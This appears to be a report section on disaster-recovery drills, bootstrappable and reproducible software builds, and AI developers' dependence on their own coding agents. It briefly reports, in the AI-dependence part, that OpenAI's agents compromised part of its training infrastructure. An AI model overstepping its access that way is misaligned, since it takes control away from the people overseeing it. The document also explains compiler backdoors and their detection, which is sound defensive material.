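Three days after the fire, the government expected to need up to a month to recover the 96 systems (Lee, 2025, *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected*). The center needed 95 days to restore everything. Staff brought back 693 systems in Daejeon by November 14 and the last 16, which they moved to a center in Daegu, by December 30, according to a report by South Korea's national AI strategy committee (국가인공지능전략위원회, 2026, *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향*).

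Some of the delay came from the order of work. Financial News' *BAI* (2026) reported that the center's 2025 manual set no target recovery times, so staff began with the most heavily damaged rooms, regardless of which systems mattered most. Of the 58 systems in the highest category, 12 took more than three weeks to restore. Ireland's health service had also lacked a ranked list of systems. In both cases, a tabletop exercise could have revealed the problem at almost no cost by asking staff which system they would restore first.

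The cabinet approved 178.2 billion won in emergency money for the recovery, mostly for new equipment. The center estimated the damage at 59.7 billion won, but the auditors put it at 351.1 billion won (about $261 million), according to The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026). More than two-thirds of the auditors' figure is indirect harm, such as lost files and time lost by officials and the public. The government counted all 709 systems as restored, including G-Drive, whose contents no longer exist.

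Some people had seen the weakness. In March 2024 an agency that used the center asked it for a recovery system for one of the country's most important services. The center replied in April that it could not build one until it had settled its general policy.

### How often organizations test

Audits suggest that organizations test recovery plans for core infrastructure much more reliably than plans for the applications people use. The Michigan Office of the Auditor General's *Disaster Recovery of IT Systems* (2025) covered 22 of the state's recovery plans. Staff had tested all 10 plans for core infrastructure in the previous year, but only 4 of the 12 for critical or highly important applications. They had updated only 2 of the 10 core plans in that time, so some of the tests may have followed outdated instructions.

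The sample can't give a rate for the whole state because it is too small and the auditors chose it partly by judgment. The rules leave a bigger gap, because Michigan does not require a plan or a yearly test for applications in its lowest category, which held 436 of the 625 on the state's list. Two of the 436 had a note that an outage could threaten lives. The auditors also warned that owners could see an application's provisional score before submitting their answers, and could change the answers until the application landed in a category that requires no testing. The department in charge replied that few people know the formula and that several reviewers check each score.

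These auditors recorded whether tests took place, not how often systems failed to recover. Figures on failed tests are scarce, partly because organizations have little reason to publish them.

Drills also tend to disappear when money is short, as NNSA's trials of FOGBANK in the pilot plant did in 2003. South Korea now requires a realistic recovery drill at least once a year, but only from agencies that already have a recovery system. In October 2026 the government promised that its most important systems would recover within an hour of a disaster (최, 2026, *공공정보시스템 1시간내 복구...국정자원 대전센터 폐쇄*). Three days later, *'국정자원 화재 잊었나'...경찰 25개 정보시스템 중 20개 재해복구 미구축* (김, 2026) reported that 20 of the police's 25 important systems still had no separate recovery system. For some of them, the police had set no date beyond "when the budget is secured".

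### Breaking things on purpose

Some organizations deal with these problems by causing failures themselves, sometimes without warning. Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, which runs South Korea's nuclear plants, built a standby computer center after an earthquake and a typhoon, meant to take over within four hours. To test it, the company cuts all power to its headquarters unannounced. Its staff told the AI strategy committee that such drills interrupt service, so they depend on the top executive being determined to hold them.

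Google has run a yearly exercise called DiRT (disaster recovery testing) since 2006. Kripa Krishnan, who led it, described it in *Weathering the Unexpected* (2012). For several days, teams across the company break live systems and rehearse disasters, and the organizers deliberately keep some experts and leaders from helping. This tests whether the remaining staff can manage with the written instructions they have. To limit the damage, a technical team reviews each test beforehand, and monitors can stop a test that goes wrong.

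Google also causes outages to expose products that depend too heavily on a single service. Many of its programs rely on Chubby, an internal service that stops two programs from changing the same thing at once. Its global version failed so rarely that some engineers began to build products that could not work without it. According to Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), if Chubby has been more reliable than promised for a whole quarter, staff switch it off briefly so that teams that assumed it would never fail find out at a time Google has chosen.

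Netflix automated the idea around 2010 with Chaos Monkey, a program that switches off randomly chosen servers in the live system. It ran during working hours, when engineers were there to respond. The company later simulated the loss of whole groups of data centers. It also built a tool that injects a fault into a small share of customers' traffic and compares that group with an equal share left alone. If too many people in the first group can't start a video, the tool ends the experiment.

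Most of the evidence that these drills work comes from the companies that run them. In September 2015 a fault at Amazon, whose computers Netflix rents, disrupted many services in one region of the United States. Netflix's engineers wrote in *Chaos Engineering Upgraded* (2015) that they had only a brief problem because they had practiced moving customers to other regions. The drills had been less useful on Christmas Eve 2012, when a fault in Amazon's load balancers, which spread traffic among servers, cut off streaming for many customers. Netflix was already practicing by switching off single servers, but it could not yet move its customers out of a whole region.

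The contrast, like Facebook's experience, suggests that drills protect against the kinds of failure they include. The evidence on how much they help is weak, because nobody has compared similar companies with and without such drills, and a company that can afford them probably builds sturdier systems anyway.

Chaos Monkey also tests automatic recovery rather than reconstitution. When it switches off a server, other software replaces the server automatically, ideally without human help. A company could pass thousands of these tests while its staff forgot how to build a server by hand. DiRT comes closer to a reconstitution drill because it makes people unavailable as well as machines.

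### When the drill causes the outage

Critics object that a realistic drill can cause the outage it is meant to prevent, and this has happened. *Site Reliability Engineering* describes a test in which Google's engineers blocked access to one test database out of a hundred to find hidden dependencies on it. Within minutes, users inside and outside the company lost access to key systems. The engineers stopped the test and tried to undo the change, but the rollback procedure failed because nobody had tested it. They restored access within an hour using another method that they had already tested. Google now requires staff to test rollback procedures before any test of that size.

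The hidden dependency existed before the test, and an ordinary fault might have exposed it when nobody was watching. Organizations that avoid drills still face the risk of working on live systems. Facebook's outage began with a routine check, and the Daejeon fire began with a safety improvement. But the ordinary fault might never have happened, so an organization has to weigh the small, certain disruption of a drill against the possibility of a larger outage later.

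Suppose a company has a 10 percent chance each year of a major failure, which would take four days to fix without practice and one day with it. Its yearly drill interrupts service for two hours. Without the drill, it would average 9.6 hours of outage a year (10 percent of 96). With the drill, it would average 4.4 hours (the two-hour interruption plus 10 percent of 24). If the chance of failure is only 1 percent, the drill raises the average from about one hour a year to about 2.2. In this example, the drill reduces total outage only if the yearly chance of failure is above a threshold of just under 3 percent, which would be higher if the drill itself sometimes went wrong.

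A failed drill can kill people. The Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 happened during an emergency power test, meant to show whether a turbine that was slowing down could run the reactor's cooling pumps until the diesel generators took over. Grid controllers needed the station's electricity and delayed the test by hours, so it fell to a night shift that had not prepared for it. The reactor's power dropped far below the level in the test plan, and the operators continued with several safety systems disabled. These mistakes, combined with flaws in the reactor's design, caused an explosion.

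Hazardous systems therefore need drills on a simulator or a parallel system, with the safety equipment left on. The drills also need a limit at which somebody must step in, like the one the organizers set for the USS *Essex*. The Chernobyl test plan had such a limit, the minimum power level, but nobody stopped the test when the reactor fell below it.

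## Rebuilding software tools from source: bootstrappable and reproducible builds

Programmers can use a spare computer to rehearse losing their tools, and a failed drill there harms nobody. For about ten years, free software volunteers have been learning how to start with almost no finished tools and rebuild the rest from source code.

Source code is the text that programmers write. A processor cannot run it, so a program called a compiler translates it into machine code, the numbers that the processor executes. The translated file, called a binary, is very hard for people to read.

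A compiler is also a program that has to be compiled, and developers usually write it in the language it translates. GCC, the main compiler for free software, is written in C++ and can compile C++, so building it from source takes a working C++ compiler, often an older copy of GCC.

A sourdough recipe is circular in the same way if it calls for a spoonful of last week's starter. If the bakery throws out its last jar of starter, it can no longer follow the recipe, even though the recipe is complete. Similarly, an organization can have the complete source code of its tools and still be unable to build them.

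### Thompson's hidden password

Ken Thompson, who helped create the Unix operating system, described a dangerous consequence of this circle in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984). He began with a harmless example. In C, programmers write `\v` for the vertical tab, a character whose number is 11. The compiler's source code has to define `\v`, but because that source is also written in C, it can define `\v` as `\v`. This works if the compiler that translates the source can already handle the symbol.

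A C compiler written in C cannot compile its own source the first time that source uses `\v`, the escape sequence for a vertical tab, because the existing binary doesn't recognize it. The programmer therefore writes the character's ASCII code, 11, in the source, compiles it and installs the new compiler, then replaces the 11 with `\v` and compiles again. The number 11 is no longer in the source, but each new compiler gets it from the binary of the one before. Y-12's old process for making FOGBANK also depended on something that the written instructions left out.

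Thompson then used the same trick for an attack. He changed the compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a secret password that would open any account. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added a second change that made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled its own source. After compiling this version once, he could delete both changes from the source. The compiler binary would still insert them into each new copy, and nobody could find them by reading source code. He concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

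Thompson actually built this compiler, though it never left his organization. According to *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, a bug made the compiler grow by one byte each time somebody recompiled it. Other programmers noticed the growth, a clue that a more careful attacker would not have left, and experimented until they broke the part that copied itself. Thompson was not sure that they ever understood what they had found.

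### Two different properties

Programmers have developed two defenses, which solve different problems. A build is reproducible if anyone who uses the same source code, build environment and instructions gets bit-for-bit identical files. *reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026) lists timestamps and the names of folders on the builder's computer as the most common reasons for a mismatch. If several people separately build a reproducible program, they can detect an attacker who tampered with only the distributor's computer, because their files will differ from the published one.

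Software is bootstrappable if it does not depend on a starting binary, or seed, that nobody can build from source. A traditional Linux distribution, an operating system packaged with a collection of programs, starts from a large seed that includes a compiler. The Guix distribution's seed was once about 250 megabytes, and its developers called it next to impossible to inspect.

A reproducible build need not be bootstrappable. If everyone starts from the same infected seed, their results will match and all be infected. Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this on the NixOS distribution in *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation*. They tampered with one non-compiler tool in the seed, then built a complete graphical installer from unmodified source. Almost every program in the installer carried their change, yet it passed all of the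 distribution's own tests.

A bootstrappable build may not be reproducible, since its chain of tools can start from a seed that anyone can check and still write the current time into every file. The developers of live-bootstrap, which builds a Linux system from a tiny seed, had this problem with early versions of Python. According to *parts.rst*, their list of steps, Python's precompiled files varied so much that the developers deleted them and accepted a slower Python.

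### From 357 bytes to a modern GCC

The smallest seed that these projects use for ordinary PC processors is a 357-byte program called hex0. It reads pairs of hexadecimal (base-16) digits and writes one byte for each pair. For example, it turns "58" into the byte that tells the processor to take a value off the stack, an area of memory. It ignores the rest of a line after a comment mark, so programmers can explain each instruction beside its digits.

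The seed is unusually easy to check because a person can directly compare its 357 bytes with its source file, which contains the same bytes written as digits. For this reason, Guix treats the binary itself as source code.

Jeremiah Orians created stage0, which covers the first part of the chain, and Jan Nieuwenhuizen leads the work on Mes, which covers the next. The live-bootstrap project continues from there to GCC 13. These are its main stages:

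| Tool | Written in | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| hex0 | Hexadecimal digits | Turns pairs of digits into bytes |
| hex1 | hex0 | One-letter labels, so that programmers need not calculate every jump by hand |
| hex2 | hex1 | Labels of any length |
| M0 | hex2 | Names for machine instructions |
| cc_x86 | M0 | A compiler for a small part of C |
| M2-Planet | That part of C | A compiler for a larger part of C |
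| Mes | Simple C | A program that runs code in another language, Scheme |
| MesCC | Scheme | A C compiler that can build TinyCC |
| TinyCC | C | A small compiler for nearly all of C |
| GCC 4.0.4 | C | A full C compiler |
| GCC 4.7.4 | C | A C++ compiler |
| GCC 10.4 | C++ | A bridge to later versions |
| GCC 13.1 | C++ | A modern compiler |

Many of these stages take several steps. MesCC cannot build the released version of TinyCC, so the developers apply 27 patches. They then recompile TinyCC three times to add kinds of numbers that the first build could not handle. GCC also needs other tools, and these have circular dependencies of their own. The chain builds seven versions of the language Perl and eight of Python, because each version can build only the next few.

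By default, live-bootstrap also starts without an existing operating system. A tiny program boots the computer and builds a basic kernel, the core of an operating system. Fiwix, a simple kernel, later replaces it and runs the build until Linux is ready.

A commenter in Hacker News' *C-compiler to compile TCC for live-bootstrap* (2025) counted 181 steps in live-bootstrap's list, and the first GCC appears nearly halfway through. A developer in Guix's *IRC channel logs* (2026) put a test run at 13 hours, though the time must depend on the computer.

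Guix uses a similar chain for everyday software. Its developers first removed about half of the 250 megabytes. In *wip-full-source-bootstrap*, Nieuwenhuizen (January 2021) announced a first working version that started from the 357-byte seed, and Guix adopted it in 2023. According to Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap*, more than 22,000 packages rest on the seed, but Guix still needs an existing Linux kernel and a 25-megabyte binary to run the first builds. The 357-byte figure therefore leaves out most of what a Guix user has to trust, and live-bootstrap comes closer to starting from nothing.

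Building from a tiny seed also requires trusting the processor and the program that starts the computer. Wheeler notes that checking a chip against its design is much harder than comparing two files.

### Steps that nobody had written down

Building the chain exposed gaps that ordinary users of the source code would not notice, because developers often include files generated by other programs to save users from running those programs. For instance, the source code of the command-line program Bash includes a file generated by Bison, a tool that the chain builds only after Bash. The live-bootstrap developers delete the file and regenerate it with an older, simpler tool. To build Bison itself, they first need a version with a handwritten part.

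The software tool Autogen ships with many generated files that only Autogen can make. Another project had to work out how to build a cut-down version that could build the full one. A company that checked only whether it had Autogen's source would not have noticed this dependency.

In the early 1990s, programmers working on the GNU tools, including GCC, made them fully reproducible. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) reports that the wider community learned of this only 25 years later, through an email list. Guix's developers also found that people had forgotten much of the old practice. The code stayed public and GCC remained useful, but few people had a reason to keep rebuilding it this way.

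New versions can also break a chain that used to work. In 2013, GCC began to require a C++ compiler to build itself, and in 2018 the GNU C library began to require Python. Almost every programmer already had both tools, so developers could make these changes without thinking about bootstrapping. The changes caused serious trouble for RISC-V, a newer family of processors. GCC added support for RISC-V only after it had started to need C++, so the old C versions that served as stepping stones could not produce programs for those processors. A developer, Ekaitz Zarraga, had to add RISC-V support to GCC 4.6.5, a version from before the C++ requirement.

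Other languages have worse breaks. According to Wikipedia, Kotlin needs both itself and a build tool called Gradle to compile, and Gradle needs Kotlin. OCaml's developers wrote its compiler in OCaml, so a separate team repaired the chain with Camlboot, a stack of new, simpler implementations that together can build the real compiler. C needed the same remedy, and M2-Planet and MesCC are new compilers that exist mainly to start the chain.

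Bootstrappable Builds' *best practices* asks compiler developers to make sure another implementation of their language, if one exists, can build their compiler. This takes little effort while both compilers are in use, and it helps avoid having to restore a broken bootstrap chain years later, which can mean reading old code whose authors have moved on.

### Diverse double-compiling

Most people will keep using their existing GCC binary without running the whole chain. Wheeler developed diverse double-compiling, a way to check such a binary with a second compiler, based on an idea that Henry Spencer posted in 1998.

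Suppose A is the compiler binary under suspicion, s is its source code, and T is a different compiler for the same language. Write c(s, T) for the file that T produces from s. In the simplest case, where A is supposed to have compiled itself, the check has four steps:

1. Compile s with A. The result should be identical to A. If it is not, the build is not reproducible and the check can't go further.
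2. Compile s with T, which gives B = c(s, T). B will not look like A, because T translates code in its own way.
3. Compile s again, this time with B, which gives C = c(s, B).
4. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

If A is honest, A and B are two translations of the same source, so they should behave the same way. Two ordinary compilers will turn a program that adds 2 and 2 into different files, but both files will print 4. Here the program is itself a compiler and its output is a file, so A and B should produce identical files when they compile s, which makes C the same as A.

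If A contains Thompson's trick, it passes the first step, because it copies the hidden change into its own replacement. But T does not contain the trick, so neither B nor C will, and the comparison in the fourth step fails.

Wheeler's dissertation (2009) proved formally that the method works if its assumptions hold. He also tried it on four compilers, including GCC and one he had deliberately corrupted, and it caught the corrupted one. The second compiler can be slow, and it can even contain malicious code, as long as that code does not affect this check. The person running the check chooses the second compiler, possibly after the attack, so an attacker would have to guess which compilers to infect.

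A match shows that the source code accurately describes the binary, but people still have to read the source to find out whether it is harmless. A match is also weaker evidence when the compilers are more alike. In the first public use of Wheeler's method on a binary outside his own tests, developers checked the Mes C compiler on three distributions with three versions of GCC and got identical files each time. Wheeler called the check valuable but limited because the three setups shared much of their software. Los Alamos and Livermore faced the same concern when their staff began to share computer programs.

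The attack by Malka and colleagues avoids the check in a similar way. Their infected tool was not a compiler, so it could be present on both sides of the comparison even if the compilers were different. Wheeler's proof still holds, because it assumes that every program used in the check is trustworthy. But someone who replaces only the compiler may wrongly believe they have met that assumption. A smaller seed makes the assumption easier to meet because it leaves fewer programs to trust.

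### How much software rebuilds today

Debian, a widely used Linux distribution run mainly by volunteers, checks its packages by rebuilding each one in the recorded environment of the original build. In May 2026, Levsen reported that in the version that will become Debian's next release, 97.2 percent of packages for ordinary PCs matched the originals, as did 98.3 percent of packages that are the same for every type of processor. In the current stable release, 95.6 percent of PC packages matched. Its security updates, which were far fewer, matched 82.7 percent of the time.

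Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing* reported that the share of reproducible packages had passed 98 percent on every type of processor. The article may reflect a misreading of Debian's "all" label, which marks packages that work on any processor, since Levsen's figures for several processor types were lower.

Since 2017 Debian had said only that packages "should" build reproducibly. On May 9, 2026 it began blocking new packages that do not, and updates that break a package's reproducibility, from its next release (It's FOSS's *In a Big Move to Linux Security, Debian Makes Reproducible Builds Mandatory*). Older packages that have always failed can stay for now, and the release team grants exemptions. Debian (2026) recorded one that September for a single package on one type of processor. Levsen guessed that the last failures would disappear around 2031 and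 called reaching 100 percent "a political decision and nothing technical". Describing it as a political decision is plausible for Debian, which can remove a package that does not comply.

Reproducibility is also high in the Nix package collection, from which NixOS is built. *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (2025) examined snapshots of the collection from 2017 to 2023. Malka and Engelen (2026) report in *Lila* that more than 90 percent of over 80,000 packages were reproducible.

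Python packages do much worse. Reproducible Builds (2026) summarized a study that used two automatic tools to rebuild 12,180 popular releases. Only 15.4 percent of one tool's rebuilds and 19.1 percent of the other's were identical to the published files. Many differences were harmless, and after the researchers applied rules to ignore these, they could treat 60.2 and 78.9 percent of rebuilds from matching source as equivalent. The looser standard is more useful, but people then have to trust the rules.

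Software that was rebuilt successfully once may not rebuild later. Another study in the same summary covered 18,904 versions of Android apps that F-Droid, a catalog of free apps, had once confirmed as reproducible. Researchers could still rebuild 83 percent of them, and 94 percent of those matched the originals, which is about 78 percent of all the versions. In about three-quarters of the failures to rebuild, a required component was no longer available. The source code and instructions had not changed, but the available components had, as the supplies had at Y-12. An organization that relies on old source code should therefore keep its own copies of every component and try a build without internet access.

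### A drill that runs all the time

Treated as a reconstitution drill, the full chain starts with a working computer, the source code, the build instructions and no finished tools except the seed. According to Guix, the community that wanted such a chain grew from two people to about 100 members of a chat channel in six years, and the NLnet Foundation paid for some of the work. The chain took years to develop, but a computer can now repeat the rebuild in hours.

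The strongest advantage of rebuilding software from source over the other drills in this report is that a program can check the result by comparing two files for an exact match. No retired designer has to certify it, and no manager can choose a convenient criterion for success, as NNSA could with the W76. This check works because a compiler can produce exactly the same output every time, which may not be true of training an AI model.

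Computers can also repeat the test constantly, which keeps the result current. Debian's rebuilding project counted 47,362 bugs in 12 years, about 11 a day, many of them in packages that no longer built. Debian can discover a problem soon after someone changes a package, while that person still remembers the change, whereas most organizations discover that their recovery instructions are out of date only during a drill or a disaster.

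Somebody still needs to check what an automatic test does. *Verifying and documenting live-bootstrap* describes an emulator, a program that imitates a processor, written to follow the early steps and find out whether they used any other binary files. It ran too slowly to compile Mes, so this check covered only the start of the chain. Staff who write a script might not notice that it uses a tool already on their computer, and the script would then pass only because that tool was there.

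The larger limitation is that the test requires no human skill. When Orians, Nieuwenhuizen and their colleagues made the chain, they had to re-derive steps that nobody had written down, but each run since has only rebuilt the tools by following their instructions. If everyone who understands M2-Planet left, runs would still succeed, and the loss would become apparent only when a new processor or a new version of GCC broke the chain and somebody had to repair it.

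Such breaks happen often enough to give a few people practice, as the work on RISC-V did. There is also some evidence that others could replace a link in the chain. In December 2025, a programmer who had reviewed the early steps presented a new C compiler for building TinyCC within live-bootstrap. According to the Guix chat log, it was significantly faster than the one written in Scheme. But the programmer could study the existing chain, so the work does not show that anyone could recreate it from scratch.

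A company could test that directly with its own build system. It could remove an important tool and its source, then ask engineers who had never worked on it to write a replacement from only a description of what it must do. As with diverse double-compiling, the replacement would only have to build the next tool in the chain correctly, not match the old tool byte for byte, and a computer could check its output against the known result.

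## How far AI developers depend on their own AI systems

AI companies now have a circular dependency like the compiler's, because they use their current models to write and debug the software that makes the next ones. That software is part of the company's AI stack, meaning the data pipelines, training code, hardware-level code, evaluation tools and serving software it uses to make and run its models. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for programmers, reports that Anthropic generates more than 80 percent of its production code with its own model, Claude.

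That percentage shows how Anthropic's staff work now, not what they could do without Claude. Most experienced engineers at these companies were writing their own code a few years ago. It is less clear how fast the ability to code unaided fades, and whether newer colleagues acquire it.

### What OpenAI measured

The most detailed figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which describes how its research staff used coding agents, AI programs that carry out programming tasks in many steps. The typical researcher used them modestly at the start of 2026, but by mid-August was using more than $600 worth of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The heaviest tenth used more than $7,000.

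OpenAI also calculated that its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. Until June, the agents' total running time had been lower than the hours people worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the ratio to 24.8 agent-hours for every eight human hours, spread over many agents running at once. The figure measures running time, so six hours spent on a failed approach count as much as six hours spent on a successful one.

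OpenAI would therefore not necessarily lose three-quarters of its research output if the agents stopped. The figure could also rise tenfold without any researcher losing skills, if the agents did work that nobody would otherwise have done. Some of their work probably is extra, since each active experimenter ran more experiments in August than in any month since tracking began in January 2025, although OpenAI's computing power had grown too. Researchers may still know how to do the work themselves but be unable to do as much of it without the agents.

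The decline in requests for human help is more worrying. OpenAI found that the number of posts had fallen in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for technical support, and it knew of no other human-run channel where the questions had moved. Several teams that held office hours for troubleshooting also saw attendance drop, and one stopped holding them. OpenAI's staff say agents are very good at this kind of troubleshooting.

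Sessions like these pass on tacit knowledge. The person asking sees how an expert narrows down a fault, and the expert learns what keeps breaking. The Tennessee Valley Authority had to arrange such coaching when its specialists neared retirement. But many of the questions may have been trivial, and the team that stopped its office hours did so to spend the time improving its systems. OpenAI did not sort the questions by difficulty, so its figures cannot show how much useful teaching has disappeared.

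OpenAI's last figure is more reassuring. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Researchers evidently still understood much of the work well enough to correct it. But an intervention might be a one-line hint or a complete change of approach, and an AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded. Noticing a mistake is also easier than doing the job. Most of the airline pilots in the NASA simulator study noticed the altimeter fault but still followed the wrong reading.

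The agents did very little high-level planning, so people still practice choosing research directions. People are delegating more of the coding, technical help and monitoring of training runs, the skills a rebuild would need most.

### Developers who would not give up AI

None of OpenAI's figures comes from a trial in which researchers had to work without agents. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, has run such trials with open-source programmers and found that the trials are becoming harder to run.

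In METR's first trial, which used data from early 2025, experienced developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI. METR began a second trial that August, which included 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks from their own projects (METR 2026). For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. The returning developers were 18 percent faster with AI and the new ones 4 percent faster, but the margins of error for both groups included no effect.

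METR thinks these results understate the benefit of AI. Some developers declined to join because they did not want to do half their work without it. Among those who joined, 30 to 50 percent said they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and one participant finished none of the tasks where AI was not allowed. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from joining.

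One developer admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 by hand. Suppose a developer has two such tasks, and eight others that each take five hours by hand and four and a half with AI. Over all ten tasks, AI cuts the total from 80 hours to 40. If the developer keeps the two long tasks out of the trial, the recorded total falls only from 40 hours to 36, and AI appears to save 10 percent of the time instead of half.

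Some press coverage exaggerated the problem. The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* said that METR could not repeat its study because developers refused to take part. But METR reported that 57 people took part, and it thought that the refusals involved a minority of developers and tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says only that "some developers" declined to join or left out some of their work.

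The refusals also show developers' preferences rather than their abilities. The person who dreaded spending 20 hours on a task could presumably have done it, and METR's participants had a median of ten years' experience. 404 Media's *Software Developers Say AI Is Rotting Their Brains* quotes developers who believe their skills are getting worse, but METR found in its first study that developers' estimates of how much AI helped them could be quite unreliable, and their estimates of lost skill may be just as unreliable.

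If an AI company asked for volunteers to work without AI, the people who depend on AI most would be the least likely to come forward, so the results would overstate how well its staff can work without it. METR had the same problem. The Navy avoided it in its 2018 check of junior officers by choosing them at random.

### Learning a new library with and without AI

The clearest evidence about learning comes from *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a trial by two researchers working with Anthropic. They recruited 52 people who wrote Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a library that helps a program do several things at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio, and half of them could use an AI assistant that could write a full, correct solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

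According to Anthropic, the group with AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67 percent. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The difference was statistically significant. The gap was largest on questions about finding and fixing errors. The group with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could easily have been chance, although four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task and nobody with AI did.

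Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users by how they had worked:

| How participants used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly debug or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
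| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so the programmers who asked for explanations may have been more curious or capable to begin with. Still, participants who relied on the assistant for debugging were the slowest and scored the lowest. OpenAI's researchers now take many of their troubleshooting questions to agents.

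Participants without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience. Anthropic calls the participants "mostly junior", but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. A veteran engineer who learns an unfamiliar part of the AI stack through agents may therefore understand it less well than colleagues would assume.

The trial lasted about an hour and tested people minutes after they had used the library, so it cannot show whether the gap would persist. It measured how well people learned something new, whereas the Polish colonoscopy study measured how experienced doctors performed a skill they already had. Staff at an AI company could lose existing skills or learn new ones less well. The learning problem would be harder to spot, because people who never had a skill show no decline in performance.

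The pilot studies also showed how hard it is to keep AI out of a test. In the first, 35 percent of participants told not to use AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25 percent did so despite stricter warnings. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform, where they could record participants' screens and confirm that nobody was cheating. An AI company's staff might be more honest than crowd workers, but AI is built into far more of their tools.

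### When the service goes down

An outage takes AI away from willing and unwilling users alike, which avoids METR's recruitment problem. Several outages occurred in September 2026. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had trouble on the same morning, September 3, which *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) called unusual. *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (Xinhua, 2026) reported that a routing error kept some users out of ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for about half an hour, and that some Grok services were down for three and a half hours. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, traced its outage to its computing center in Memphis and apologized to the "compute partners" it had affected. Nobody has confirmed that the three outages had a common cause, but a company that plans to use a rival's model as its backup should check whether the two companies share any suppliers.

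Codex failed again on September 25, for 68 minutes. An OpenAI vice president of research was on a plane and first blamed its bad Wi-Fi, according to *OpenAI黑色星期五！Codex全面宕机，硅谷码农提前“过节”* (2026), a report in the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. This suggests that at least some of OpenAI's researchers lose Codex when its customers do. Four days later, an outage at Anthropic stopped many users from starting new sessions in Claude Code, its coding tool, according to the company's status log, *Elevated errors on claude.ai, Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Claude API* (2026). If Anthropic's engineers use the same service, such an outage disables one of the tools they would use to repair it, as happened to Facebook's engineers in 2021.

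In July 2026, OpenAI shut down part of its training infrastructure after its agents had compromised it. The company later restored it with tighter restrictions.

Most accounts of what people do during outages are anecdotes. The engineer Yuchen Jin had four long tasks running when Codex failed, then gave up and went to the gym. Jin also joked that a Claude outage in February had cut productivity in Silicon Valley by 90 percent, according to NDTV's *Brief Claude AI Outage Led To "90% Productivity Drop In Silicon Valley"*. *Claude outages lay bare software developers' growing reliance on AI* reports that many programmers turned to other kinds of work during another Claude outage.

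*AIDA* (2026) has better data, on people who write executors, which are automated programs that trade on the Ethereum blockchain to profit from price differences. The study matched public blockchain records with 709 outages at 17 AI companies. During OpenAI outages, people released new executors at 0.68 times the normal rate (95 percent confidence interval 0.48 to 0.94), and this drop remained after the researchers accounted for cloud computing failures on the same day. Trading by existing executors hardly changed during AI outages.

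After an outage, releases rose to about twice the normal rate, though this estimate is much less certain. If it is right, many of these developers had waited for the service to return. Waiting makes sense for people who expect the service back within the hour, even if they could write the program by hand. Short outages therefore show that people have changed how they work, but not whether they have lost the ability to work the old way.

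In 2023 Italy blocked ChatGPT for four weeks. *Beyond Code* (2025) found that the output of open-source developers who lost access fell by 6.4 percent. Another study of the ban, summarized in *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), found that less experienced developers produced more and better work without ChatGPT. The two studies disagree about some of the effects, but both cover a period when people used ChatGPT to answer questions and still wrote most of the code themselves. A four-week ban now would probably be far more disruptive.

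### The nearest evidence on rebuilding

People trained large models before AI could help much. In 2022 Meta released OPT-175B, a language model about the size of OpenAI's GPT-3, along with the logbook its engineers kept during training. Susan Zhang and colleagues reported in the accompanying paper that the run used 992 graphics processors and took about two months. Hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts, and the team replaced more than 100 machines.

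The training itself also went wrong. A model learns by adjusting its internal numbers to reduce its prediction error, and several times the error shot up. The engineers went back to an earlier saved copy, reduced the size of the adjustments and continued. They also tried a different method of adjustment, but progress stalled and they switched back.

The OPT-175B logbook is valuable because it records failures and guesses as well as the final settings. The FOGBANK team would have benefited from a similar record of the original makers' trials. However, the logbook describes an older and simpler kind of system. Companies now train much larger models, with long later stages of training that OPT-175B did not have. The logbook proves only that a small group had the skill to train a model like OPT-175B in 2022.

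In April 2025 OpenAI published a conversation about building GPT-4.5, which had taken hundreds of people. Sam Altman, the chief executive, asked how small a team could retrain GPT-4 from scratch. Alex Paino, who had worked on GPT-4.5's training, thought five to ten people could probably do it. Another researcher, Daniel Selsam, said that just knowing something is possible makes it much easier, the same advantage that later atomic bomb programs had over the Manhattan Project.

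Experts have a poor record of estimating such numbers, as Robert Oppenheimer's early estimate for the atomic bomb showed. Paino had better grounds for his estimate, because OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 and had recently used a fairly small team to train another model of similar ability. But his five to ten people could have relied on OpenAI's existing code, computers and colleagues. His estimate therefore covers repeating a training run with the AI stack intact, not rebuilding the stack.

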